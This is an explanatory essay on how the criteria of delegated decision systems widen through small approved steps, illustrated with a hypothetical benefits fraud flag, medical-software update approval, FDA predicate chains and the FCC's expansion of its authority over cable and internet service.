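# How the criteria of delegated AI decision systems widen by small steps, and how audits can detect it

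## What it means for a system's criteria to widen

Governments, lenders and firms leave many decisions to software, such as which benefit claims to check for fraud, which borrowers get a loan and which travellers to search a second time. A delegated decision system is software, with or without AI, that makes or influences such decisions under criteria someone else has set. A criterion is a rule that determines which cases get which treatment. Staff may write the rule, or a program may derive it from past data. The system's mandate is the purpose and limits under which a council, parliament or board first authorised it.

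A system's criteria widen when a change makes them cover more people, conduct, data, purposes or consequences than before. An office adds a data source, includes another group or lowers a threshold, usually for a reason that everyone involved would accept. Over some years, these changes can take a system far from its mandate without any single step looking like a departure, so auditors, courts and the public find widening hard to catch.

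### A benefits office and its fraud flag

Suppose a county office pays rent support to low-income tenants. It receives 40,000 new claims a year and cannot check them all, so the county council approves software that scores each claim from 0 to 100. The score estimates how likely the tenant is to have left wages off the form. The software flags claims that score 80 or above, about 2,000 a year. A caseworker then phones the tenant and asks for payslips, while the rent support continues.

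The criterion behind the flag has five elements. Each can widen independently of the others, and one can easily think of an extension to each that a sensible manager would approve.

| Element | What the council approved | A small extension | The office's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find undeclared wages | Find undeclared partners in the home as well | Both lead to overpayment |
| People | Tenants with new claims | Tenants who renew as well | Wages often change after the first claim |
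| Data | Claim form and employers' payroll reports | Bank deposits as well | Payroll reports arrive three months late |
| Cut-off | 80 | 75 | Two new caseworkers have time for more checks |
| Consequence | A phone call while payment continues | Payment stops until the check ends | Recovering overpaid money later is slow, and hard on tenants |

Some of these extensions are much easier to see than others. A cut-off of 75 might raise the count to 3,000 flags, which any annual report would show. Stopping payments adds no flags, so the report looks the same as last year's even though each flagged tenant now loses the rent money. The extensions also interact. Bank deposits include money from relatives, so the system now also flags tenants who have no wages to hide. The council approved only a phone call about payslips, but a tenant who renews in her fourth year, with a gift from her sister in the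 account, can now lose a month's rent if she scores 76.

In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Markus Naarttijärvi, who traced Swedish surveillance law from 1945 to 2013, sorts its growth in a similar way. The law can cover a wider range of people, the data can give a deeper picture of each person, and the safeguards can weaken while the aim stays the same. The picture can deepen without any change in the law. In the 1960s, a record of the numbers someone called from a landline revealed fairly little. The same legal category now includes a phone's location minute by minute, yet Swedish legislators kept reusing the old privacy assessment almost word for word. The benefits example has no separate row for safeguards, but the loss of one shows up in the cut-off or the consequence, for instance if the office lets the software stop a payment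 before a caseworker has opened the file.

The origin of the criterion also matters. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, distinguish software that applies rules people wrote by hand, software that imitates past human judgements, and software that learns its rules from data by predicting some outcome. Somebody normally has to edit a handwritten rule to widen it, though programmers who translate a vague policy into code may end up making policy by filling the gaps themselves. A learned rule can widen when the office retrains the model on newer claims, and the model then flags different tenants without anyone having decided that it should.

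### Three explanations for one rising count

Suppose the office flagged 2,000 claims last year and 3,000 this year. The manager may have moved the cut-off. Or the rule may be the same, but staff apply it differently. For example, intake clerks have a box marked "income unclear" that affects the score, and they may tick it more readily after a newspaper story about fraud. Or perhaps the claims have changed because a warehouse closed and its former workers now live on irregular delivery pay. The incoming claims would then score higher even if staff applied the same rule in the same way.

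Lowering the cut-off and ticking the box more readily both widen the criterion. The warehouse closure is a population shift, which is a change in the cases that arrive. An auditor who mistakes it for widening wrongly accuses the office of loosening its criterion. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because an office that has loosened its practice can offer the closure as the explanation.

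The rise in autism diagnoses is a well-studied example of the same puzzle in medicine. The earliest population study, in Middlesex, found 4 cases per 10,000 children, while recent data on UK schoolchildren show 1 in 57, a 44-fold increase. *Autism spectrum disorder* (2026) argues that the core diagnostic criteria have persisted, but that subtle changes in how clinicians interpret and apply them have lowered the threshold for diagnosis and greatly increased prevalence.

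Estimates of such effects vary widely. In Denmark, recorded autism prevalence rose by 400% between 1995 and 2010. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* (2026) cites a registry analysis by Hansen and colleagues, which attributed about 60% of that rise to changes in reporting practices alone. In California, King and Bearman reviewed the records of 7,003 clients of the state's developmental services. *Autism prevalence and the limits of diagnostic expansion* (2026) reports that they could trace 26.4% of the growth in the autism caseload between 1992 and 2005 uniquely to diagnostic change, in which clinicians added autism to an existing diagnosis of intellectual disability or replaced an earlier diagnosis with it. These shares measure different things in different systems, so neither is a general rate. The rest of the Californian growth is not necessarily a rise in autism itself,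 since better identification and easier access to services also bring in previously uncounted people.

The odds that a Californian client would acquire the diagnosis rose in years when the official criteria or the state's guidelines changed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the criteria stayed the same and only practice loosened. If researchers with thousands of individual records have trouble telling a changed rule from a change in how it is applied, a benefits office that keeps yearly totals cannot do it. The office would have to apply the old and the new criteria to the same claims.

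### Koops's definition of function creep

When a system expands beyond its purpose, the usual term is function creep. Hundreds of publications use the term each year, but the first paper about the concept was *The concept of function creep*, by the legal scholar Koops (2021). Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

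In the definition, "proper activity" means what the system is there to do, as opposed to everything it could do. A clerk who uses the fraud software to look up a former husband misuses it, but its proper activity has not changed. "Transformative" means that the change is a difference in kind. Moving the cut-off from 80 to 75 is not transformative, because it gives the office more of the same, but stopping the rent is, because it turns an enquiry into something close to a penalty. "Imperceptibly" modifies "transformative", and means that people don't notice they now run a different kind of system. The changes themselves need not be secret, and in the benefits office each one has a memo. The transformation is "therewith contestable" because nobody saw it and so nobody debated it. People can fairly ask for that debate now, though they may still conclude that the change was a good one.

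Innovation also changes what systems do, and few people object to it for that reason. According to Koops, function creep differs because it involves a qualitative change that those responsible have not sufficiently acknowledged as transformative and in need of discussion.

This is why Koops treats the label as an argument as well as a description. "Creep" is pejorative, with overtones of slowness, stealth and uncanniness. A tenants' association that calls the bank-deposit check function creep is claiming that what looks like a continuation is a transformation, and demanding that the office discuss it. The office can dispute both the claim and the demand. An auditor can therefore measure widening, by comparing the current criteria with the first approved version, but people then have to argue over whether the difference amounts to a transformation, and so to function creep.

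### Two objections

Koops recommends that those in charge regularly assess how the system functions. Where it has crept, they should either argue that the change fits the system's purpose or make the change more acceptable. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, thinks such remedies wrongly treat creep as an exception in a system that designers otherwise control. Designers build face recognition and similar systems to be open to new uses, and in Kornweitz's view a changing function is how any algorithmic system normally operates.

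Kornweitz adds a case in which a possible new use put workers at risk, although no function had changed. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food aid agency, works with local partners who enter aid recipients' biometric data into a database. When the WFP announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data analytics and defence firm, to streamline its logistics, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government because they might now appear to be supplying data to American agencies. According to the WFP, Palantir had no access to the personal data.

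An audit of criteria would have found nothing wrong there, which is a limit of such audits. The larger claim is harder to accept in full, because even if all change of function is normal, an office still has to know which changes need a decision, and it needs something to compare them with. Kornweitz argues more convincingly that dominant interests decide what counts as a system's purpose, so the baseline, the first authorised version of the criteria, carries their norms. Comparing today's fraud flag with what the council approved shows how far the flag has moved, but not whether the council treated tenants fairly in the first place. Repurposing a system can even help to show whether its original criteria were fair. Kornweitz cites Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who took an algorithm that scored patients' health risks and inferred the patients' race, which the algorithm did not use. They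 found that it rated black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it used past costs as a stand-in for need.

Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, finds a different gap. Dedyaev understands function creep as a system growing to do more than its designers intended. Welfare systems, however, both support people and control them, and the emphasis can shift from support to control without any change in the official purpose. Dedyaev calls this support-control convergence. The proposed indicator is who bears the cost of a false positive, which in the benefits office means a flag on an honest tenant. The office bears it while payments continue during a check, but the tenant bears it once payments stop.

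Rennie, Atuire and colleagues (2023) had already raised the worry that care can turn into control. In *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa*, they pointed out that tracking that helps aid workers support displaced people can also help an authoritarian government follow its opponents. In that example a new user has a new aim, whereas Dedyaev's argument is about systems whose stated aim stays the same.

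Dedyaev used 52 documents to code six state and county systems on six parameters, at fourteen points in time. New York's fraud detection for unemployment insurance is the clearest example of the argument. The quality of appeals scored 1 on a scale from 0 to 3 at both dates, because claimants could appeal but bore the burden and the cost. Although the score stayed the same, the appeal board came to presume guilt, the agency found fraud without having to prove intent, and claimants could not reach a live agent. Over the same period, the agency extended the tool to another programme, the Excluded Workers Fund. That extension is function creep in the ordinary sense, but a review that looked only for new functions would have missed that appeals had become worse.

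In these cases, routine changes never moved a system from control back towards support. Dedyaev argues that this is because an agency can cite money saved in a budget request but cannot easily cite a crisis that did not happen. But this mechanism does not always move a system towards control. Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention programme uses the same broad type of risk prediction, but it imposes no sanctions and leaves the cost of errors with the state. None of its six parameters moved towards control in four years.

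One person did all the coding, and, as Dedyaev acknowledges, the documents are densest where a system ended in conflict, so the study probably misses quiet shifts. In the established systems, the declared function, the appeals and the legal form changed while the distribution of error costs did not, so the indicator looks more useful for predicting which systems will drift than for measuring how far they have drifted. Koops's definition of function creep refers to a change in proper activity, which need not be an expansion, so a shift from helping to policing might count after all. Much of the gap closes if the consequence of a flag counts as part of the criterion, provided that auditors record what happens to tenants as well as what the procedure prescribes.

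### When a widening is legitimate

Widening is often justified. If tenants' wages change after the first claim, it makes sense to check renewals, and a council that considered the question from scratch might well order it. A widening is legitimate when someone with the authority to decide on it does so openly, after considering the total change.

In the benefits office, openness means that tenants and councillors can learn of a change and the reasons for it. Who has the authority to make a change depends on the element. A manager can probably match the cut-off to the number of caseworkers, but stopping the rent affects what tenants are entitled to, so that decision belongs with the council or the legislature. Having the total in view means that whoever decides sees the distance from the baseline on all five elements, because each step may be approved even if nobody would have approved the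 combined change.

Evidence of equal treatment cannot replace any of this. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) puts legitimacy before fairness, since the question of whether a system should have power over people precedes the question of how it should use that power. Even if the office showed that its flag is wrong equally often for every ethnic group, it would still have to say who agreed that a flag should stop the rent.

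*Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (Ameen, Towfiq and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-step test for courts to apply when an agency wants to reuse city data or functions for security. A court would establish the original purpose and its legal basis, then the new purpose and whether it is materially different. It would look for explicit authority for the new purpose and for limits on scope, retention, sharing and access. It would also ask which rights and groups are at risk and who oversees the system independently. The paper bases the test on legal doctrine but does not present it as settled law. Because the test goes back to the original purpose, an agency cannot defend its latest step merely by pointing to the one before. But the test applies only when there is a new purpose. Of the five extensions in the benefits office, only the search for undeclared partners would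 clearly trigger it. The manager could lower the cut-off and stop the rent without triggering it at all.

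## Why a series of acceptable changes can end somewhere nobody approved

Suppose the county council lets the manager of the benefits office revise the fraud flag without a vote, provided that no revision enlarges the flagged group by more than 5%. The first revision can take the office from 2,000 flagged claims a year to 2,100. The second starts from 2,100, so it can reach 2,205, and the third can reach 2,315. After fourteen revisions that each obey the limit, the total can reach 3,960, nearly double the original number, since 1.05^14 ≈ 1.98.

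This happens because each version can be close to the one before it while the last is far from the first. If B is 5% more than A and C is 5% more than B, then C is 10.25% more than A. The council's limit relies on stepwise comparison, which means judging each version only against the one before it. If the council had set the limit against the baseline, the office could not have gone above 2,100 without a vote, however many revisions it made.

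The doubling time depends on how often the office revises the flag. With one revision a year it is fourteen years, and with one a month it is little more than a year. A yearly total also may not show the change. Suppose each revision drops 100 claims that the old version would have flagged and adds 100 others. The count stays at 2,000, but after fourteen revisions it may include as few as 600 of the claims that the baseline would have flagged.

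### Bio-creep in drugs and medical software

The same problem occurs in drug trials, where statisticians call it bio-creep. A company that doesn't expect its new drug to beat an existing one can run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse by no more than a fixed margin. If each trial compares a new drug with the latest one that passed, drugs can get gradually worse even though each of them passed its own trial.

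*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether bio-creep would also occur in medical software that manufacturers keep retraining on data from new patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just proposed letting manufacturers release updates under a procedure agreed in advance, but had not said how to decide which updates to approve under it. Bio-creep is a greater risk with software than with drugs because manufacturers can change software quickly and cheaply.

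The study judges a program by its sensitivity, which is the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity, which is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable relative to an older version if neither measure falls by more than a margin and at least one of them rises. With m_k for the score on measure k and ε for the margin, this means:

m_k(new) ≥ m_k(old) − ε for every k, and m_k(new) > m_k(old) for at least one k.

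The margin is useful because it lets a manufacturer give up a little sensitivity for a large gain in specificity. But as few as two acceptable updates can make a program worse on both measures. For example, a program might start at 80% on both, with a margin of 5 percentage points. One update lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25%. The next raises sensitivity to 78.75% and lowers specificity to 78.75%. Each update is acceptable relative to the version it replaces, but the program now scores 1.25 points below the original on both measures.

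### An error budget

The outcome therefore depends on which earlier version serves as the reference. A regulator could compare each update with the last approved version or with the first. It could also approve every update, or none. Feng and colleagues tested these four policies and two stricter ones that require an update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far.

The stricter policies also deal with luck. A test on a limited number of patients will sometimes pass a bad update by chance. At the usual 5% level this happens in up to one test in twenty, so a manufacturer that keeps proposing bad updates will eventually get one through. An error budget limits the total. It works like this:

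1. The regulator decides how many bad approvals it will tolerate on average in any window of time. In the simulations this was 0.2 per 15 periods. An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable relative to any version approved earlier.
2. When the manufacturer proposes an update, the regulator spends part of the budget on it. The amount spent is the highest chance it will accept of approving the update if the update is bad. An even split over 15 proposals would give each about 1.3%.
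3. The regulator compares the update with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. It can use the full amount for every comparison, because a bad update gets through only if the test goes wrong at the first version relative to which the update is unacceptable.
4. If the data don't settle the matter, the regulator tests again as more patients arrive, until a deadline. All these repeated tests share the same amount.
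5. Once the test has dropped out of the window, the amount returns to the budget.

Without that return, the budget would run down and the regulator could approve almost nothing more. But the guarantee covers each window, not the whole life of the program, so ten windows in a row could contain two bad approvals. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic policy they tried gives both permanent protection and quick approval of good updates. They suggest experts could review the program thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic procedure.

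One of the two strict policies has a fixed budget. Under the other, the budget grows as versions improve. An approved version that beats the previous benchmark, with no margin allowed, becomes the new benchmark, and each new benchmark in the window adds another 0.2 to the budget. Approvals alone don't add to the budget, because a manufacturer could then increase it by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

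### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 5 points. In the "steady decline" simulation, for 200 periods, every proposed update improved one measure and worsened the other by twice as much, as in the example above. In the "rise and fall" simulation, the proposals improved for 15 periods, then alternately worsened for ten and improved for ten. The counts of bad approvals below are the highest averages in any window. Specificity was always within half a point of sensitivity.

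| Policy | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | – | – | 15.00 | 76.2% |
| Compare with last approved version | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 79.1% |
| Compare with first version | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 76.6% |
| Compare with every approved version, fixed budget | 0.00 | 77.8% | 0.00 | 78.7% |
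| Compare with every approved version, budget with rewards | 0.00 | 77.7% | 0.00 | 78.7% |
| Never update | 0.00 | 78.8% | 0.00 | 69.7% |

In the steady decline, comparison with the last version produced bio-creep. The regulator approved about nine updates, and sensitivity ended more than 7 points below that of the original program. Comparison with the first version prevented nearly all of this. (The table leaves out approving everything, which always ended in a program no better than guessing.)

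In the simulation where proposals improved and then got worse, the ranking of the policies reversed. By the time the proposals began to get worse, the first version was much worse than the one in use, so an update could undo most of the progress and still compare well with the first version. The regulator approved more than 40 versions, and quality swung up and down. Comparison with the last version did best on average, because a worse proposal was now compared with a good program. Feng and colleagues write that comparison with the first version did worst in this simulation, but their table shows that it was the worst only among the policies that tested updates. Approving every update and never updating both had lower averages.

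It makes more sense for the council to compare each revision with both the previous version and the baseline than with the baseline alone. If the office improves its data and cuts the flagged group from 2,000 to 1,200, a later revision could raise it by two thirds at once and still match the baseline. The council could allow increases without a vote only if they are at most 5% over the last version and at most 20% over the first. If each revision added the full 5%, the fourth would need a vote, because the total increase would be about 22% (1.05^4 ≈ 1.22).

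Strict policies also delay good updates. In a simulation where every proposal improved both measures by 4 points over the version in use, average sensitivity was 79.0% under approving everything, 77.1% under comparison with the last version and 75.3% under the fixed budget.

China's medical regulator, the NMPA, has chosen a reference somewhere in between. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a manufacturer that retrains its model on new data must submit the change for review only if the change in performance since the last registration is statistically significant. The reference therefore moves only with a new registration, and several small updates in between can together trigger a review. The burden of proof also differs. In the test by Feng and colleagues, the manufacturer must show that an update is acceptable, and with little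 data it will fail to do so. Under the Chinese rule, having little data makes a significant difference harder to find, so a change is more likely to escape review.

### When the cases change as well

All of this assumes the patients stay the same. In another simulation, Feng and colleagues let the relative quality of versions fluctuate over time. The fixed-budget policy then approved updates that were worse on average but happened to look better during the test, and average sensitivity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for a program that never changed.

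A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), addresses this problem with a method that runs several approval policies side by side. After each period, the method gives more weight to the policies whose approved versions made the smallest errors. The program can also abstain from making a prediction, for a fixed penalty. As long as the population changes by only a limited amount at a time, the average error stays below that penalty plus a margin.

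No fixed policy was best in all four of Feng's simulated settings. Repeated tests against a fixed standard worked well in a stable population and badly when the population shifted just after each approval. A cautious policy designed for hostile conditions did the reverse. Only the variant of the new method that chose among twelve policies matched or beat the best fixed policy in all four.

Feng then used ten years of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to predict which patients would die there. The average error of a model that nobody updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every quarterly update brought the average over the whole period down to 0.075, and the new method kept it at around 0.08. When the task was to predict star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews, the unchanged model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.15. Leaving criteria as they are therefore also carries a risk,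 because a population shift can make an unchanged rule worse. In the benefits office, the software would abstain by passing a claim to a caseworker without a score.

Both studies also assume a supply of fresh cases with known outcomes. If such data are expensive, a developer will want to reuse an old test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) warns that the developer learns something about the test data from each verdict, so later versions can come to fit the test better than the task. The paper offers procedures that limit the chance of approving even one unacceptable update, but they assume that the developer doesn't deliberately use earlier results to overfit.

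These results are only an analogy for widening criteria. Feng and colleagues measure accuracy and hold the intended use of the software constant, whereas a fraud flag can become more accurate while it covers more people and has more serious consequences for them. The reasoning about margins also applies to anything an office can count, such as flagged tenants or data sources. It is harder to apply to purposes and consequences, because nobody can say whether stopping a payment is within 5% of making a phone call. The office also can't measure sensitivity, because it checks only the claims it flags and never learns how many other tenants left wages off the form.

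### Devices approved because they resemble older devices

Most reviewed medical devices reach the US market through a system of stepwise comparison, in which intended use can change a great deal. Since 1976, the manufacturer of a typical moderate-risk device has been able to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate, instead of proving directly that it is safe and effective. This procedure is called 510(k), and the predicate may have gone through it too.

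Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010) give an example in *Left to Their Own Devices*. In 1995 the FDA cleared a kit that tests for illicit drugs. Ten years later it accepted the kit as the predicate for software that helps to diagnose autoimmune disorders, and in 2008 it accepted that software as the predicate for a test that identifies where a tumour originated. All three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database. Hines and colleagues call such a series "predicate creep", and they say they chose their cases as illustrations, not as a random sample.

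The best-known chain ends in a hip implant. The FDA was supposed to move all high-risk devices to a stricter procedure that requires clinical data, but it had not finished, and metal-on-metal hips were among those left. In July 2008 it cleared one of them, DePuy's ASR XL, without a clinical study. By 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

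Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the ASR XL back through 95 devices and more than five decades, and found three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976 at the start of the chain. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Comparing the ASR XL with these early hips would therefore not have helped unless someone had also checked how well they worked.

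Another weakness of the chain was that no earlier device had combined the ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and approximate head size, although each had appeared in earlier devices. The benefits office could likewise copy each of its extensions from some other county and end up with a set that none of those counties had adopted in full. One failed implant can't show how often such chains cause harm, and Ardaugh and colleagues say only that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. The high rate of repeat operations appeared in the Australian registry after nine months.

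Long chains of predicates are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited a single predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165. Flaws can travel down such chains because some devices cite a predicate that was recalled, about 4.3% of them according to one estimate in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*.

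The closest parallel to widening criteria is in AI software for radiology, where chains of predicates can change what a program is for. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced these chains for all 98 computer-assisted detection, diagnosis and triage devices that the FDA had cleared by October 2023. A program that finds bone fractures served as the predicate for one that finds breast lesions, which then became the most frequently cited predicate for later breast software. In another chain, software for breast lesions on ultrasound led to software for coronary artery disease, also on ultrasound. But most of the devices had not drifted like this. Youssef and colleagues found mismatches in function only among the 25 programs that help with diagnosis, not among the 67 triage programs or the 6 that only detect findings.

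It is harder to say whether this drift has hurt patients. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) also found that tasks changed often along the chains in radiology, but that only a few recalls might have involved the AI components. The low number of recalls is weak reassurance because so few devices have been tested for their effect on patients. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that, of 1,357 authorised AI devices, researchers found only three that anyone had tested on whether they improve patients' health.

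### Why reviewers let small steps pass

Sometimes the rules require a reviewer to approve a device. RAPS reports that in 2012 the head of the FDA's device centre said it had to clear a device with an eligible predicate, the older device used for comparison, unless the agency or a court had ordered the predicate off the market. A manufacturer's voluntary recall of the predicate was not enough. Reviewers therefore had to compare the new device with the predicate while ignoring much of what people had since learned about the older device.

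More often, a reviewer could object but doesn't. Eugene Volokh argues in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) that this can happen without stupidity or bad faith, because people have little time for policy questions and spend it on large changes. Most would say they don't much care about a ban on one rare type of rifle. When a change seems small, it also makes sense for them to defer to experts or officials they usually trust. Legislators have more time than voters but many more questions to decide, so they defer as well. Journalists prefer new stories to the sixth or seventh step in an old one.

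Reputation matters too, because someone who fights a tiny change looks petty or extreme. A councillor who demanded a debate on moving the cut-off from 80 to 79 would probably annoy colleagues whose votes she needs for the school budget. Even judges behave this way, according to Volokh. If earlier courts imposed liability in four similar cases, a busy judge may quickly accept a fifth that lies among them and save close scrutiny for cases that stand out, which a gradually widening system never produces.

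Small steps don't always win. In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, a version of the same argument on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh points out that people who oppose any tax increase may be easier to defeat once, over a rise from 20% to 40%, than ten times, over rises of 2 points each. Small changes pass most easily when supporters care a great deal and opponents only slightly. That fits fraud control in a benefits office fairly well, since the office has a budget to protect and few tenants will ever hear of a new cut-off. However, Volokh argues from examples rather than measurements, and he says the subject needs empirical research.

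### Did one step make the next more likely?

Volokh argues that a decision you find appealing can materially increase the probability that others will later make one you oppose. Many people regard slippery-slope arguments as fallacies, and some are, such as the argument that an office with a fraud flag at 75 must one day flag everyone, but Volokh's claim is more modest. A common objection is that people who can stop now can also stop later. Volokh answers that they may still be able to but no longer want to, because the earlier decision has changed their attitudes, their costs or the balance of power between them.

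Showing that the steps came in order isn't enough to support the modest claim. Volokh quotes a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that a measure to keep minors away from cigarette machines was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000, the same health commission banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. The earlier measure may have made the ban easier to pass. But if public opinion had turned against smoking in the meantime, the commission might have passed the ban anyway. Volokh concedes that these two explanations are often hard to tell apart.

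Showing that the later decision was less likely without the earlier one requires a mechanism as well as a comparison. Stepwise comparison supplies a mechanism that anyone can check without a theory about attitudes. Under the council's 5% limit, the manager may go to 2,205 flags from 2,100 but not from 2,000, so the first revision made the next one permissible. Permission alone does not make a step likely, because somebody still has to want it.

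When the steps are of different kinds, evidence that one led to another has to come from outside the rule. Suppose the benefits office added bank deposits to its data and a year later began to stop payments during checks. The bank data could have led to the stopped payments, perhaps by making the flags look reliable enough to act on. An auditor could look for that reasoning in the manager's memo, then compare the office with similar counties that never obtained bank data. If those counties still only phone their tenants, the bank data probably contributed to the change. If they began to stop payments in the same year, a common cause such as a cut in state funding is the better explanation.

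## How agencies stretch a legal mandate, and what courts require of a change

Legislatures delegate decisions much as the county council does, and courts were dealing with the results long before agencies used software. A legislature passes a statute that sets a purpose and some limits, and leaves an agency, such as a benefits department or a communications regulator, to write the detailed rules. The agency has only the powers the statute gives it, so people who think it has exceeded them can ask a court to strike down what it did.

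*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) summarises the usual argument for delegation, which is that the world is too complex and changes too fast for Congress to write every rule, so Congress relies on agencies to build expertise and respond quickly. But a statute that leaves an agency room to respond is usually worded broadly enough to support uses its drafters never thought of.

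### Cable television and the internet

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried for about fifty years to extend its powers under one such statute. The Communications Act of 1934 gave it express powers over broadcasters and over common carriers, such as telephone companies, which must serve everyone on fair terms. The Act predated cable television. The first commercial system opened in 1950, and early systems picked up broadcasts with a well-placed antenna and sent them by wire to paying homes.

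In 1959 the FCC concluded that cable operators were neither broadcasters nor common carriers, and that it had no general power over every business connected with communications. It asked Congress for a new law, but the Senate sent the bill back to committee. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968), Justice Harlan describes how the FCC then "gradually asserted jurisdiction" over cable. It began with the microwave companies that carried signals to cable systems, because it could already regulate them as common carriers. Next it made rules for the cable systems that used these microwave links. By 1966 it had extended the rules to all cable systems and had banned them from bringing distant stations into the 100 largest television markets without its permission.

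All this was meant to protect local television. The number of cable systems had grown from about 550 in 1959 to 1,847 in late 1965, and some brought in stations from more than 600 miles away. The FCC feared that local stations would lose viewers and advertising, and Congress had told it to distribute broadcasting fairly among communities. When a San Diego station complained about cable systems that carried Los Angeles channels, the FCC stopped those systems from expanding into new areas until it had held hearings. The Supreme Court upheld the order, ruling that the FCC could regulate cable as far as this was "reasonably ancillary" to its responsibilities for broadcasting, and left the limits of that power for later cases.

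Judge Tatel describes the later steps in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2010), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 1972 the Supreme Court considered an FCC rule that made cable operators produce their own programmes. Earlier rules had kept cable from harming broadcasting, but this one made operators promote the aims of broadcasting policy, such as giving communities more outlets for their views. Four justices accepted promoting those aims as a justification for the rule. Chief Justice Burger cast the fifth vote to uphold it but warned that the FCC's position strained "the outer limits" of its authority.

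The FCC also blocked states from regulating two-way uses of cable, such as one computer sending data to another. It argued that its two victories had given it power over everything cable operators did. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit disagreed, because it could not see how rules on such traffic served broadcasting. Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down rules that made cable systems set aside channels for public use. The rules treated operators as common carriers, which the Act barred the FCC from doing even to broadcasters. Congress gave the FCC express power over cable in 1984.

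The argument resumed over internet service after several customers found in 2007 that Comcast, a cable company, was interfering with file-sharing programs. The FCC had no express power over Comcast's internet service, having ruled in 2002 that such services fell outside the Act's categories for both telephone and cable. It therefore claimed ancillary authority again, relying mainly on statements of policy in which Congress favoured the growth of the internet and "rapid" and "efficient" communication. Because Comcast had already agreed to manage its network differently, the FCC ordered it only to disclose the details and report on its progress.

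The D.C. Circuit struck down even this, holding that each new use of ancillary authority had to "be independently justified" by its connection to a power that Congress had expressly granted. The FCC couldn't rely on its success with an earlier rule. Nor could it rely on a statement of policy alone, which can help a court interpret a grant of power but doesn't itself grant any. The judges also objected that accepting the FCC's theory would "virtually free the Commission from its congressional tether". The FCC's lawyer had said at the hearing that the same argument might one day let it regulate the price of Comcast's internet service, and the judges could think of few rules for telephone, broadcast or cable companies that the FCC would then be unable to impose on internet providers.

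The judges compared the newest step with the statute rather than with the step before it, and they considered everything else the same argument would allow. This let them catch a step that was small in itself without adding up all the steps since 1968. But courts had approved the first two extensions, and they could stop the later ones only because somebody sued. Comcast could afford to challenge an order it had already obeyed, but a tenant whose rent support has stopped usually can't afford to sue.

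### The duty to explain a change

The FCC also relied on a 1996 provision that required it to encourage broadband. But it had ruled in 1998 that this provision gave it no separate authority, and it had never withdrawn that ruling. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because an agency may not silently depart from an earlier policy.

That principle comes from FCC v. Fox Television Stations, a 2009 Supreme Court decision. For years the FCC had not acted against broadcasters over a single, isolated swear word, and then it decided that it could. The Court upheld the change. An agency has to show that it knows it is changing course, that the statute permits the new policy and that there are good reasons for it. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a fuller explanation if the new policy rests on findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if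 people have come to depend on the old policy.

In Encino Motorcars v. Navarro (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a Labor Department rule issued without that explanation. Since 1978 the department had accepted that car dealers need not pay overtime to service advisors, the employees who discuss repairs with customers. In 2011 it reversed this position with almost no explanation, although dealers had based their pay arrangements on it for decades.

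Under both cases, an agency only has to explain how its new policy differs from the current one, so the benefits office could make all fourteen of its 5% revisions with an honest memo for each. The duty to explain is more useful against unacknowledged changes. If the office hasn't noticed that a retrained model has started to flag a new group of tenants, it cannot show that it knew it was changing course. Agencies that comply also leave a series of dated explanations that someone could later read together.

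### Going back to the statute

When an agency or president claims a power of great economic and political significance, courts also apply the major questions doctrine, under which vague words are not enough and Congress must have clearly authorised the power. The Supreme Court most recently applied the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

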